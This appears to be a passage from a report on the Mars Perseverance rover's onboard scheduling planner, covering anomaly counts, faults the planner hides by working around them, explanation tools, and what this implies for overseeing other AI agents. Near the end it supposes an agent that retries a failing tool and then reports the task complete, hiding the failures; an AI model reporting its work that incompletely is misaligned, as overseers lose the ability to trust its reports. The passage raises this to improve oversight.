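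Another test covered how the software handles a condition about an activity it can't find. It treats any such condition as false, even one that requires the activity to be absent. For example, if B may run only if X is not in the schedule, and X doesn't exist, the software does not schedule B. Few people would guess this rule, so a person explaining the result from the plan alone could easily make a mistake that the code or the written rule would prevent.

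| Measure | By 29 January 2025 | By 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Martian days covered | 429 | 656 |
| Scheduling runs | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Operators' activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 |

Reich and Chien count six in-flight anomalies involving the planner by January 2025. Gaines, who covers the first year, reports two anomalies in which the rover lost an activity. In one, an activity did not fit, partly because of the software. In the other, the rover rejected a plan file that operators had activated in an unusual way. Chien gives no newer count, but reports that by September 2025 the mission had returned to fixed timetables only during solar conjunction, when the Sun is between Earth and Mars.

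*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes the new tools and procedures on Earth, and counts 25 anomalies out of 159 for the whole mission. Far more of the 25 were caught on Earth than on the rover. Waldram attributes six of them to activity failures, of which 1.5 are put down to flaws in the flight software, 3.5 to flaws in the thermal data and one to a flaw in a process on Earth. The halves presumably mean that one failure had two causes, so even with the full code and a trace, engineers could not always name a single deciding factor.

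Thermal data, which scripts and people prepare on Earth, was blamed for more than half of the failures. A trace of the scheduling steps would not have been enough to explain these failures, because the engineer also had to find out where a number came from and who had checked it.

### Faults that the planner works around

JPL spent two years studying how people would operate more autonomous spacecraft in deep space. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports that an onboard planner changes what counts as a normal day. When a spacecraft follows a fixed timetable, engineers can predict its state closely, and a mismatch suggests a fault. With a planner, a small difference in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different day even when everything works correctly.

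A failing part can go unnoticed because the planner works around it. Suppose a heater is wearing out and takes two minutes longer each week to warm a camera. The planner keeps the heater on longer, delays the photograph slightly and still completes the plan. If a reviewer asks why the photograph was late, the answer "because the camera was still cold" is faithful, and the record confirms it. The reviewer could check a hundred such answers without noticing that the heater is failing, because each explains a single choice and the fault appears only in the trend over several weeks.

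Hazelrig and colleagues credit the flexibility of Perseverance's planner with preventing several nuisance faults, which are alarms that stop the rover when it is in no real danger. The same flexibility could hide the first signs of a real fault.

To catch such faults, engineers have to examine the spacecraft's condition separately from whether its plan succeeded. Castano and colleagues designed a reconstruction tool that compares the states the planner predicted with those the spacecraft measured. It also finds earlier simulations that resemble what happened, so a power engineer can check whether the battery drained faster than it should have on a similar day. For the planning stage, JPL's project page describes tools that would advise operators to "add/change this constraint" to fix unwanted behaviour.

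The study also recommends creating the role of autonomy engineer for someone who understands both the planner and traditional operations and can translate between them. Perseverance's team had a similar specialist for about six months after the planner took over, then passed the duties to other engineers.

Castano and colleagues tested their designs in a simulated multi-day mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Spacecraft operators used mock-ups of the tools, and the researchers concluded that the operators could confidently interpret the planner's decisions. The researchers do not report a comparison with operators who lacked the tools, or how often the confident interpretations were correct.

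### What may explain the good record

Nobody has operated Perseverance's planner without these tools, so no one can tell from its record how much they contribute. Other safeguards could also account for that record. Gaines describes layers of protection beneath the planner, which check its commands just as they would check a person's. The planner can't change the times of radio contacts. At first, operators had to keep activities in a fixed order, and more than 150 staff took part in training.

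Explanations may not have been the main source of trust. According to Waldram, operators came to trust the planner once they were used to writing constraints, the developers had validated the ground model, and the rover was saving time and energy. Hazelrig and colleagues observe that unfamiliar failures can shake the confidence of experienced operators, who tolerate them because the benefits are so large. They add that users cannot see some workarounds in the heating software, so the rover's behavior occasionally seems physically impossible.

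The number of anomalies also includes only those that someone noticed, so it would miss a poor schedule that finished without an alarm. JPL could learn more by having engineers diagnose old cases from its archive of over 10,000 scheduling runs and giving only half of the engineers the rerun tool. All the published accounts of the planner come from people at JPL, so a test by outsiders would be especially useful.

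### What carries over to other agents

Engineers can rerun a neural network policy and would normally get the same action if they have stored its inputs, its constants, the version of its code and any random numbers it used. But the trace would contain no constraints from which to find a minimal conflicting set, so they would have to experiment with the inputs instead. If the drone has explicit safety limits outside its network, a program like Crosscheck could explain why those limits blocked an action, but not why the network proposed it.

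Language-model agents are harder to rerun because the company that supplies the model may replace it, and a web search may return something different the next day. The record has to include the exact text the model received, the model version, its settings and the result of every tool call. Even then, one rerun is not enough, because the model's output is partly random.

A binary search through the agent's history could help find the message that led to an action. Engineers would cut the history in half, see how often the agent still takes the action, and continue with the half in which the rate changes. The search is less reliable here than in Crosscheck, because a later message can easily undo the effect of an earlier one. For a short history, testing every step would be safer.

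The warning about hidden faults applies almost unchanged to these agents. An agent whose search tool fails half the time may keep retrying until a search succeeds, then report that the task is complete. A reviewer who reads only the final report won't learn that the tool is failing, so the record should include the number of retries and workarounds as well as the results.

Perseverance has also followed routes planned by a language model. NASA reports that generative AI did the analysis for drives on sols 1,707 and 1,709, in December 2025, and *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude. Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* describes how Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples in images from orbit and produced a complete path, and how engineers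 then checked the commands. Engineers with a good map don't need an explanation from Claude to check that a path avoids the boulders. Reviewers of an agent that answers a company's email rarely have anything like that map, so they have fewer ways to check an action without knowing the reason for it.
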